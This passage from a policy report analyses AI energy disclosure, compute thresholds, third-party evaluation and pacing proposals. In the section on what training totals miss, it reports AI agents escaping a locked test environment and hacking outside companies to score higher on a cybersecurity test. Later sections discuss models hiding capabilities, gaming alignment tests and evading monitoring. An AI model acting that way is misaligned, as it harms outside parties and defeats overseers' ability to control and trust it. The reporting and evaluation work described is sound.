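The first choice affects the training energy figure most. Leaving out development would have understated Olmo 3's energy use about fivefold, even without counting data generation. Leaving out the servers and building would have roughly halved the figure, and using the 2024 global average PUE of 1.56 instead of the data centre's own 1.2 would have raised it by 30%.

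## Whether disclosure reduces environmental harm, and what else might

AI's environmental harms occur in particular places. Power plants emit carbon dioxide, gas turbines beside a data centre pollute the neighbours' air, cooling systems draw on local water supplies, and new power lines can raise other customers' bills. Sceptics of disclosure therefore argue that an energy figure for one training run is irrelevant. It does not show where the developer used the electricity or which power plants generated it, and it does not affect who pays for the lines.

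The sceptics are mostly right to doubt that disclosing figures for single training runs reduces environmental harm. Their case against disclosure in general is weaker, because companies in other industries have typically cut their emissions or energy spending by 3–8% after they had to publish figures. But those companies published annual figures for whole sites or businesses. Most other ways to reduce the harm, such as carbon prices and electricity tariffs, don't require figures for individual models.

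### How much electricity one training run takes

OpenAI has not published the energy used to train GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch AI's compute estimate of $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP allows a rough calculation. Training on H100 chips at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision would have used about 0.9 terawatt-hours, including Epoch AI's usual allowances for server and building overhead. Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic could reduce that to about 0.3 terawatt-hours.

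As a cross-check, Astra's training energy can be estimated from that of xAI's Grok 4. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a second-hand figure of 0.31 terawatt-hours for training Grok 4, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4's compute at about half of Astra's. At the same energy per operation, Astra would have taken about 0.6 terawatt-hours.

That is a small part of what data centres use in a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published the totals below in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* and in the full report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). Ritchie quotes the figure for AI-focused sites.

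| Electricity use | Terawatt-hours | A 0.6 terawatt-hour run as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 0.12% |
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 155 | 0.4% |
| Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, 2024 | 110 | 0.5% |

Electricity use at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, so the run's share of the 2026 total would be smaller still.

A run of this size matters more to the place that hosts it. Over three months, 0.6 terawatt-hours is a steady draw of about 270 megawatts, roughly what 230,000 American homes use. According to Ritchie, data centres already take more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, compared with about 1.5% worldwide. But the grid has to supply a data centre whatever its chips are doing. When a training run ends, the owner will usually use the chips for another run or for users' requests, so local electricity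 demand changes little.

Experiments and other development work use much more energy than final training runs. If final runs accounted for about a tenth of energy use, as they did of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024, a developer working at Astra's scale would use about 6 terawatt-hours on development. Six such developers would use about 36 terawatt-hours, nearly a quarter of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows that the total energy used for training and development isn't negligible, even though the amount used by any single run is.

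### How electricity divides between training and use

Spencer and Singh conclude that the balance of AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference". Estimates of the split vary. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, cite 60% for inference, from the Electric Power Research Institute's 2024 white paper, which also repeated the unsupported 3 watt-hour claim about ChatGPT. One estimate put inference at 44% of OpenAI's compute.

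These estimates may both be about right, because OpenAI does an unusual amount of research, while many companies only run models that others have trained. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate training from inference. Inference probably uses at least half of AI's electricity, development uses most of the rest, and the final training runs of the leading models use a few per cent.

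It is even less clear what all the inference is used for. Ritchie works through a calculation from the IEA report in which 10 billion chatbot text queries a day, at a deliberately high 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 2% of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. Training doesn't account for the rest either, since it would take 500 runs the size of Grok 4's to use 155 terawatt-hours.

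Ritchie suggests the remainder goes to video generation, business software, and AI built into search results, social media feeds and advertising, but companies don't publish a breakdown. Requiring every developer to disclose the energy used in its final training runs would explain almost none of this. Policymakers would learn much more from an annual breakdown of each company's AI electricity use by purpose.

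### An experiment with energy labels

Users' choices can also save energy directly during inference. The developer has already used the training energy by the time anyone opens a chatbot, but every request uses more.

Klesel and Messer tested whether an energy label would change that choice. They recruited 365 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and offered each a choice between two fictional models with the same name, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. A control group of 192 saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw an energy rating from A to G, like the one on European fridges. The five-star model was rated F and the three-star model B.

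The share of people who chose the three-star model was 4.7% without the label and 39.3% with it. The label had a stronger effect on people who cared more about the environment, although this concern made no measurable difference without it.

This effect is very large and would almost certainly be smaller in practice. Nothing on the screen gave the control group a reason to choose the weaker model. In real services, small models are often cheaper or faster, so some users already choose them and a label would change fewer choices. The participants also did one low-stakes task in a session of about ten minutes. A lawyer checking a contract might be less willing to give up two stars. For comparison, Klesel and Messer cite research in which showing households how their energy use compared with their neighbours' typically reduced their use by 2%.

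People who chose the model labelled efficient were less satisfied with it, giving it a median score of 5.33, against 6.00 among those who chose the other model. They also rated its quality lower. Both models were in fact OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so neither was better. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people expected a weaker model and experienced one. That is plausible, but the participants chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people who picked the efficient model might be harder to please.

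Klesel and Messer also checked whether people who had made the green choice then felt free to use the model more. They found no significant difference in the number or length of prompts. The test could not settle the question, because by their own calculation it had only a 5–12% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed.

Even a label that worked this well would save little electricity if only chatbot users saw it. In tests that Spencer and Singh report, the chips used 0.31 watt-hours for a text answer from a large model and 0.05 for one from a medium-sized model. If people chose between those two models as they did in the experiment, the label would cut energy use by about 30%. But text queries account for perhaps 2% of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres, so the label would save well under 1% of those data centres' electricity.

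In the same tests, an agent that reasoned at length and called a model several times to complete one task used about 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much as the medium-sized model's answer. Software often decides which model an agent calls, so no user looks at a label. Klesel and Messer suggest that services could instead automatically send each request to the smallest model that can handle it. The company running the service would need to know each model's energy use per task, but wouldn't have to publish the figures.

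### What happened when other industries disclosed

Other industries provide better evidence on whether disclosure changes what companies do. Since 2010 the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required large industrial sites, generally those that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes each site's figure. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, before and after the programme began. The reporting plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7% relative to the others. The effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies.

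Some of that improvement came from moving emissions rather than cutting them. Yang and colleagues found that companies with both reporting and non-reporting plants shifted emissions to the plants that didn't have to report.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found a 7.9% fall in emissions at facilities covered by the same programme. Tomar attributes the fall to benchmarking, as managers could compare their own site with similar ones once the figures were public.

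The United Kingdom has required its listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe, using plant-level records from the EU's carbon market. The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. The plants' emissions were already public in the carbon market's records, so it seems to have made a difference to put a company total in the annual report, where investors would see it.

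Several American cities require the owners of large commercial buildings to measure and disclose their energy use. *Does Information Provision Shrink the Energy Efficiency Gap?* (Palmer and Walls, 2015) compared office buildings in four of these cities with offices elsewhere and found that the laws reduced utility spending by about 3%. *Estimating Energy Savings from Benchmarking Policies in New York City* (Meng, Hsu and Han, 2017) found larger savings of 6% after three years and 14% after four. New York also made many of the same owners commission energy audits, which may explain part of the difference.

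None of these studies randomly assigned companies to disclose, but together they are fairly good evidence that disclosure leads to modest cuts. Those who acted were mostly the sites' owners and managers, some of them probably under pressure from investors. There is much less evidence that ordinary customers acted.

### Whether AI has a similar audience

The benchmarking effect is weaker for AI developers than for power plants because developers already have a much stronger reason to save chip-hours, and therefore energy, than a disclosure rule would give them. Renting an H100 for an hour costs about \$2 at the price DeepSeek assumed. In that hour, the chip and its share of the server and building use about 1.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly 10 cents at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

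Disclosure is more likely to change where a developer trains and what power it uses. Developers have little financial reason to prefer clean electricity, even though emissions depend heavily on the local grid. A developer that had to publish location-based emissions might choose a cleaner region for its next run. If it published only its total energy use, the lower emissions would not show.

Disclosure rules could also lead developers to shift work between categories, much as emissions shifted between power plants. If a rule covered only final training runs, a developer could report less by moving work into data generation or experiments. It is already hard to decide what the reported figure should include.

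The most likely audience for disclosure is companies that buy AI in bulk and have promised to cut their own emissions. They could act on energy per token, since it would affect their emissions totals. Training energy would count toward those totals only as a share added to each token. Shareholders of Google and Microsoft could press for cuts, as investors in British companies may have done, but they would probably look at company-wide totals. Klesel and Messer knew of no earlier evidence on whether AI energy labels work, and their own study covers individuals rather than corporate buyers.

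All the successful schemes also showed change over time, which a one-off training figure cannot do. A power plant's annual reports show whether it is improving or getting worse. A developer reports each model once and then trains a different one, so a rise from one model to the next could reflect waste, a larger model or a change in what the developer counted.

### Measures that address the harm directly

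Governments can also act on emissions, pollution, water use and bills without waiting for disclosure to change behaviour. Only one of the main options requires figures for individual models, and those figures are for inference.

| Measure | Main harm addressed | What the authority needs to know | Model-level figure needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | Emissions | Fuel burned at power plants | No |
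| Clean-power requirement | Emissions, and local air pollution if it covers on-site turbines | When and where each site uses electricity, and who supplies it | No |
| Efficiency standard for buildings | Wasted electricity and water | Power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water use of each site | No |
| Efficiency standard for models | Electricity used per task | Energy per task in a common test | Yes, for inference |
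| Tariff for large users | Other customers' bills | Each site's expected and actual demand, and the cost of serving it | No |
| Siting limit | Local pollution, water use and land use | Plans for each site | No |

**Carbon pricing** charges power plants for their emissions, and they pass the cost on through the price of electricity. At \$50 a tonne, electricity from a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour would cost 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour. That would add less than 3 cents to the cost of an H100-hour, about 1.4% of the \$2 rental price, so it would barely affect how much developers train. It would mainly affect power companies, because the charge would be higher for coal than for gas, and higher for gas than for wind. The EU has had a carbon market since 2005. The United States has no national carbon price, though California and some north-eastern states have their own schemes.

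**Clean-power requirements** would make data centres buy or build low-carbon electricity. Many already do so voluntarily. Spencer and Singh report that technology companies signed about 40% of the world's corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and that data-centre companies' contracts now equal almost half of the sector's electricity use. A strict rule would go further by requiring clean generation on the same grid in the same hour, which would require hourly figures for each site. It would also have to cover on-site turbines. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. To make this supply reliable, operators need to build 30–70% more on-site capacity than the site's demand.

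**Efficiency standards** work best before construction. Cutting a building's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 saves a quarter of its electricity, but PUE depends largely on location and cooling design, which owners can't easily change afterwards. The EU's planned minimum standards would address this. They wouldn't stop a data centre from doing wasteful work efficiently, though an efficiency standard for models might. Both kinds of standard make computing cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it. Spencer and Singh say that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025.

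### California's new tariffs

Higher electricity bills have moved legislators more than any other harm, but new data centres don't always raise prices. According to the IEA, a large, steady customer can lower average prices where a grid has spare capacity, because fixed costs are spread over more sales. Where supply is tight, the utility has to build new lines and power plants. If the data centre then uses less power than its operator promised, or closes early, other customers may have to pay for the new lines and plants.

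In 2025 California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a separate electricity rate for data centres, but the legislature reduced his bill to an order for regulators to report on the issue by 2027. LAist noted that the findings probably wouldn't be ready for lawmakers to use in 2026. AB 222 and a bill offering incentives for clean energy both failed in 2025, according to CalMatters.

Lawmakers then acted without waiting for the report. On 28 August 2026 they announced a compromise, reached with Governor Gavin Newsom's participation, on Padilla's SB 886 and Assembly Member Rick Chavez Zbur's AB 2383. Both bills passed three days later. *Newsom Signs Seven New Laws Regulating Data Centers Amid Statewide Backlash* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Newsom signed them on 21 September with five other data-centre bills. The year before, he had vetoed a bill on reporting water use, and CalMatters' *Newsom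 clamps down on California data centers* (2026) calls the signings a pivot.

The two laws direct the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private electricity companies, to write special rates for data centres. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Nation-Leading Data Center Regulations Head to Governor’s Desk* lists what the data centres must pay for:

- all the transmission upgrades needed to connect them
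- all the generation needed to serve them
- a larger share of the costs of preventing and paying for wildfires than they bear now

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) adds that data centres will face charges if they leave early, and financial consequences if their demand grows more slowly than forecast. They can reduce what they owe for new generation by building zero-emission power on site, but only by the amount that power supplies. This gives them a reason to build clean power, which an ordinary tariff wouldn't do. The commission still has to decide which data centres qualify and how much they will pay, so there is no evidence yet on whether the rates protect other customers. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed the package and has argued that more regulation could drive development out of the state.

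None of this depends on what the chips are used for, so a data centre that trains a frontier model would pay under the same rules as one that streams films.

### Siting limits and the November votes

Local governments can refuse a data centre. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

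States and cities have also gone further. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul paused some state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, while officials study their effects. Another of the seven California laws, SB 887, ends data centres' blanket exemptions from environmental review. The California cities of Oakley, Gilroy and Richmond have put new projects on hold.

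A siting limit is the surest way to protect one town's air and water, but it can send the data centre somewhere worse. Singapore paused new projects in 2019 and has only recently invited applications for another 200 megawatts. Neighbouring Malaysia has since become a main driver of the region's data-centre growth, helped by its own incentives. If a company moves a project from a clean grid to a coal-heavy one, residents near the original site benefit but global emissions rise. Only a measure that covers both places, such as a carbon price or a clean-power rule, can prevent that rise.

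### Which data come first

Supporters of disclosure reply that governments can't design any of these measures well without better data. Assembly Member Diane Papan, who wrote one of California's disclosure bills, made the same point about measurement as Kaveh Madani did for the UN initiative (Liou, 2026, *Bay Area lawmakers push data center transparency, send bills to Newsom*). The IEA also wants technology companies to disclose more about their energy use so that planners can forecast demand.

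They have a good point about electricity planning. In December 2024, Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large users for about 63 gigawatts, most of it for data centres. By January 2026, requests exceeded 230 gigawatts, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85. Companies will never build many of these projects, and a developer may apply in several places for a single data centre. If the operator builds for all of them, customers could pay for lines nobody needs. If it builds for too few, prices could rise when the projects that do get built start drawing power.

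The new California laws try to solve this by requiring applicants to disclose whether they have applied to connect the same data centre elsewhere. In August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of the projects in the queue, covering their electricity demand, water use, ownership and incentives. Both states want information about planned data centres before they are built, which training totals could not provide.

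Water rules need local data as well. AB 2469 bars California's local governments from approving a data centre until its developer discloses the expected water use, and AB 2619 makes operators report their water sources and consumption. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's earlier bill, AB 222, originally required developers to publish energy figures for each model. She was also behind one of the 2026 disclosure bills, which places the duty on data-centre operators instead. Maxwell's account of the seven laws includes no requirement to report anything about a model.

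Forecasting electricity demand is the strongest reason to disclose training figures for individual models, but the IEA makes its projections without them. It starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and how much power those servers draw. This method covers all server use, including training and inference, but it can't show which use is growing or how demand would change if people switched from chatbots to agents. To answer these questions, the IEA would need to know how companies divide their electricity among uses and how much energy each kind of task takes.

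## Whether training compute indicates danger, and what else might

The safety argument for disclosure depends on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more likely to be dangerous. This is true enough for compute to help a regulator pick models for closer examination. But compute is a poor way to tell which of two leading models is riskier, and it has become less reliable for this since 2024.

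### Evidence that compute tracks capability

Until 2025, each new model in OpenAI's GPT series took roughly a hundred times as much compute to train as the last, according to Transformer, and each was much more capable. But methods and data also improved between releases, so not all of the gains came from more compute.

tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares eight text-only Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. These models are a cleaner test because Meta released them within eight months, so its methods probably didn't change much. Their test results followed a trend with compute. GPT-4.5, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as that trend predicted.

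The gain from extra compute is fairly modest. In the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted to 809 models, ten times as much compute raises a model's score on a broad test from 50% to about 69%. A developer that found a tenfold more efficient method would get the same improvement without using more compute. Training compute therefore separates models well when it differs by a factor of a thousand, but today's leading models may be within about a factor of ten of each other.

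### What a training total misses

With training efficiency improving about fivefold a year, a capability that took $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2023 would take about $8 \times 10^{22}$ in 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that capabilities that first appear in the leading models will probably be widely available in less than a year through open models that run on a personal computer.

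Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning further weaken the link between training compute and danger. OpenAI's o1, for example, far outscored GPT-4o after relatively little extra training. Training compute also doesn't measure how many copies of a model work together. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a swarm of agents, some of which sacrificed themselves for the group. A single copy of the same model might have done much less, though its training compute would have been identical.

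A small model can also inherit capabilities from a larger one by training on its outputs. Keep the Future Human, an essay that proposes hard limits on AI, suggests adding the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's total. DistilBERT took 3% as much compute to train as the model it imitated, so its total under this rule would be 103% of the larger model's compute. The rule makes sense as a measure of capability, but it's hard to apply when a developer trains on a competitor's outputs, because the developer won't know how much compute the competitor used.

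### The case of GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 had continued the series' hundredfold growth in compute, its pretraining would have taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP.

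OpenAI had practical reasons for this. By one estimate, a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have occupied about half of its GPUs for three months. OpenAI already had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one available to it was large enough, according to the company's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. The model was also expensive to run, and OpenAI charged \$75 per million input tokens for it, compared with \$5 for GPT-4o. More training after pretraining could improve a smaller model for much less money.

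GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about \$5 billion in 2024 to \$9 billion in 2025.

A regulator that ranked OpenAI's models by final-run compute would have paid more attention to GPT-4.5 than to GPT-5, the stronger model. Using compute only to decide which models to examine might have worked, since GPT-5 probably still took more than the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. It is less certain that GPT-5 crossed California's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-4 took roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by the usual estimate, which suggests about $2 \times 10^{26}$ for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, so it could have fallen on either side of California's threshold.

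Epoch AI expected compute to rise again with GPT-6, and it apparently did. Epoch estimates that GPT-6 Astra used $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, more than four times that rough figure for GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models are a bigger problem for thresholds. If Claude Fable 5.1 stayed under the company's $10^{26}$ ceiling, California's threshold would not have covered it, even though it is almost as capable as Astra.

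### The critics and the reply

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, was an early criticism of compute thresholds. Hooker pointed out that small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which was trained the year before with about five times as much compute. She thought fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, and recommended thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

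The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers get better results mainly by letting models compute for longer when they answer, he argues, training thresholds stop working. A model could fall below the threshold and become dangerous only when someone paid for enough inference. The effect is less clear if developers use the extra inference in training. A company could have a slow, expensive version of a model produce good answers, train a faster model on them, and repeat. This might count as training compute, but much of the progress could happen before anyone outside the company saw it.

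Defenders of thresholds accept most of these facts. But Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, which can be useful even if it ranks models badly. A false alarm means a developer runs some unnecessary tests, while missing a dangerous model is much worse, so the threshold should be low.

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), give the best answer to Hooker. More efficient methods let small developers match older models, but they also let the biggest spenders build better ones. These spenders will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and a government that watches them gets some time to prepare before smaller developers can afford it.

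That answer looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2023. If capabilities spread within a year, the government has little time. If Anthropic did nearly match Astra on far less compute, the company using the most compute may not be first. Pilz and colleagues' argument still holds for comparing a frontier company with a university group, but it does little to help a regulator choose among frontier companies.

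It's also difficult to keep a threshold up to date when developers keep their figures secret, because a regulator needs to know both the compute and the capability of recent models to decide where to set it. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says that in 2022 Google published detailed results on how compute, data and model design relate to capability, and calls for companies to resume such openness.

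### Revising the EU's threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that the number of models above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP will grow to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 models will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends technical parts of a law. Reviewing the threshold was reportedly one of the Commission's priorities for 2026. It was still $10^{25}$ FLOP in December.

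Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP would cut the number of models covered by roughly half, but it might exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026. A relative threshold has the same problem. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would cover a steady 14–16 models a year. With Astra as the largest, that threshold would now be $9.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is close to $10^{26}$.

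The AI Act already offers a partial solution, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. It can consider test results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The Commission would do better to keep the threshold low and quickly release weak models from the extra duties than to raise the threshold and rely on noticing the strong models that fall below it. Keeping it low would require enough staff to handle a few hundred models.

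### Other ways to notice a dangerous model

| Measure | What it can detect | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | An unusually large training run | Before training | Misses efficient models |
| Capability tests | What a model can do | During or after training | Good models outgrow the tests |
| Published safety framework | What a developer promises to do | Before training | The developer can change it |
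| Duties based on developer size | Companies able to build leading models | Before training | Doesn't distinguish between their models |
| Incident reports | Actual misbehaviour | Afterwards | The developer must notice it and report it |
| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models and safety practices | Throughout, if access is continuous | The public may see only the conclusions |

Capability tests indicate danger much more directly than compute does. But when METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did too well for the tasks to show the limit of its abilities. METR relied partly on trends instead, and judged that Mythos 5 was a roughly normal advance on earlier models. A compute figure would have been useful here, because an evaluator who knows that a model was trained with ten times as much compute as the last one has a reason to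 look harder for a surprise.

By September, METR (2026) was relying mainly on the developer's own evidence to assess Claude Mythos 5.1. It used Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text. Outside capability testing can therefore depend on the developer about as much as a compute declaration does.

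Safety frameworks are easier for a developer to revise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a complaint that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that a model was safe enough. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models, with a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. GPT-5 supports this approach, because the compute OpenAI used for the final training run fell while its research spending rose. However, regulators could use a spending trigger to decide which companies to watch, but not to judge when those companies' work becomes dangerous.

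Incident reports provide the strongest evidence of danger. Axios reported that the attack on Hugging Face led Sam Altman to say OpenAI had paused its model training. Amodei gives the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. But relying on incidents means waiting for one, and the next might do much more damage.

### What METR's review of Anthropic depended on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how many judgements a safety assessment involves. It argues that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment which Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that misaligned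 models might cause.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

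A compute total would have added little to most of this. It can't show whether a model hides its abilities or whether anyone would catch the model misbehaving. Compute is evidence of capability, which was the main reason for METR's reassurance, but Jurkovic and colleagues already had better evidence from test results.

Training compute would be more useful for deciding when to recheck a judgement about a model's danger. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. If the next model took five times as much compute, any reassurance that depends on limited capability would need checking again, and a regulator could learn this before training began. Compute figures would still not reveal a jump in capability that came from better methods.

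METR made better use of compute data in its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the study required internal data over time, which one model's compute total can't replace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

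Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes compute and training details among its examples of commercially sensitive information that the company won't publish. Anthropic instead offers evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The October review had a narrower basis, since Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions to it.

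Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are asking evaluators to verify safety claims before anyone knows how to state those claims properly. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on alignment tests. Compute has an advantage here because a developer can state it as a number with a definition, and somebody else can check it.

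### Slowing down by agreement

That advantage matters most if rivals agree to slow down and don't trust each other to comply. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help in building the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. In the text quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They don't call for a slowdown now or say what companies should report. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws went further and called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

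*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for a US law, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

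Most of this concerns capability and conduct. To enforce the waiting period, an evaluator would need to know when the company finished a model, how much better it was than the last one, and whether researchers had used it too early. Computer logs would help, but the total compute used to train the model would not. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and pushed back its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

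Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. The group's model suggests why a limit on training runs might not be enough:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

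In the model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, would delay dangerous capabilities by only an estimated two or three days if the rest of the company's research continued. Lifland thinks that is slightly too low, and all these results are very uncertain. But the reasoning is plausible. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a rule that counted only final runs would not cover most of the work.

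A cap on research compute would require each company to declare its total computing capacity and how much of it goes to research, training and serving users. Under a related proposal from IFP, a US think tank, companies would have an incentive to move compute to other work, such as serving users and developing applications, if automated research crossed a danger threshold. A government would again need to know how companies divide their compute. That breakdown would reveal much more than one model's training total, and rivals would learn a lot from it.

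A government can send inspectors or evaluators into companies in its own country, so it has alternatives to compute declarations. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying pacing commitments, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But the United States and China are unlikely to give each other's evaluators employee-like access to their AI companies. A rival government can count chips and power supplies more easily than it can check test scores, because scores are hard to check without access to the model and a country could hide its best model altogether.

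This is why proposals for international limits mostly use compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* was an early draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a more detailed plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and verify how they are used. The agreement would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$ FLOP. The first limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as it would allow. The second limit would close the gap that GPT-5 exposed, since a country couldn't make up for a small pretraining run with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

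Each country would have to declare where its chips were and how it used them. Inspectors would be looking for undeclared training, so the compute total for a released model would hardly matter. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that trusted and confidential ways to verify claims about frontier AI could reduce the danger of an arms race.

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed compute limit ineffective, even if every country obeyed it. If efficiency kept improving fivefold a year, a $10^{24}$ FLOP run three years into the agreement could do what now takes more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The agreement would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. That ban would probably be much harder to enforce than the compute limit, because a few researchers with a modest number of chips can develop a better training method without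 attracting attention.

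## Whether confidential or approximate reporting avoids the risks

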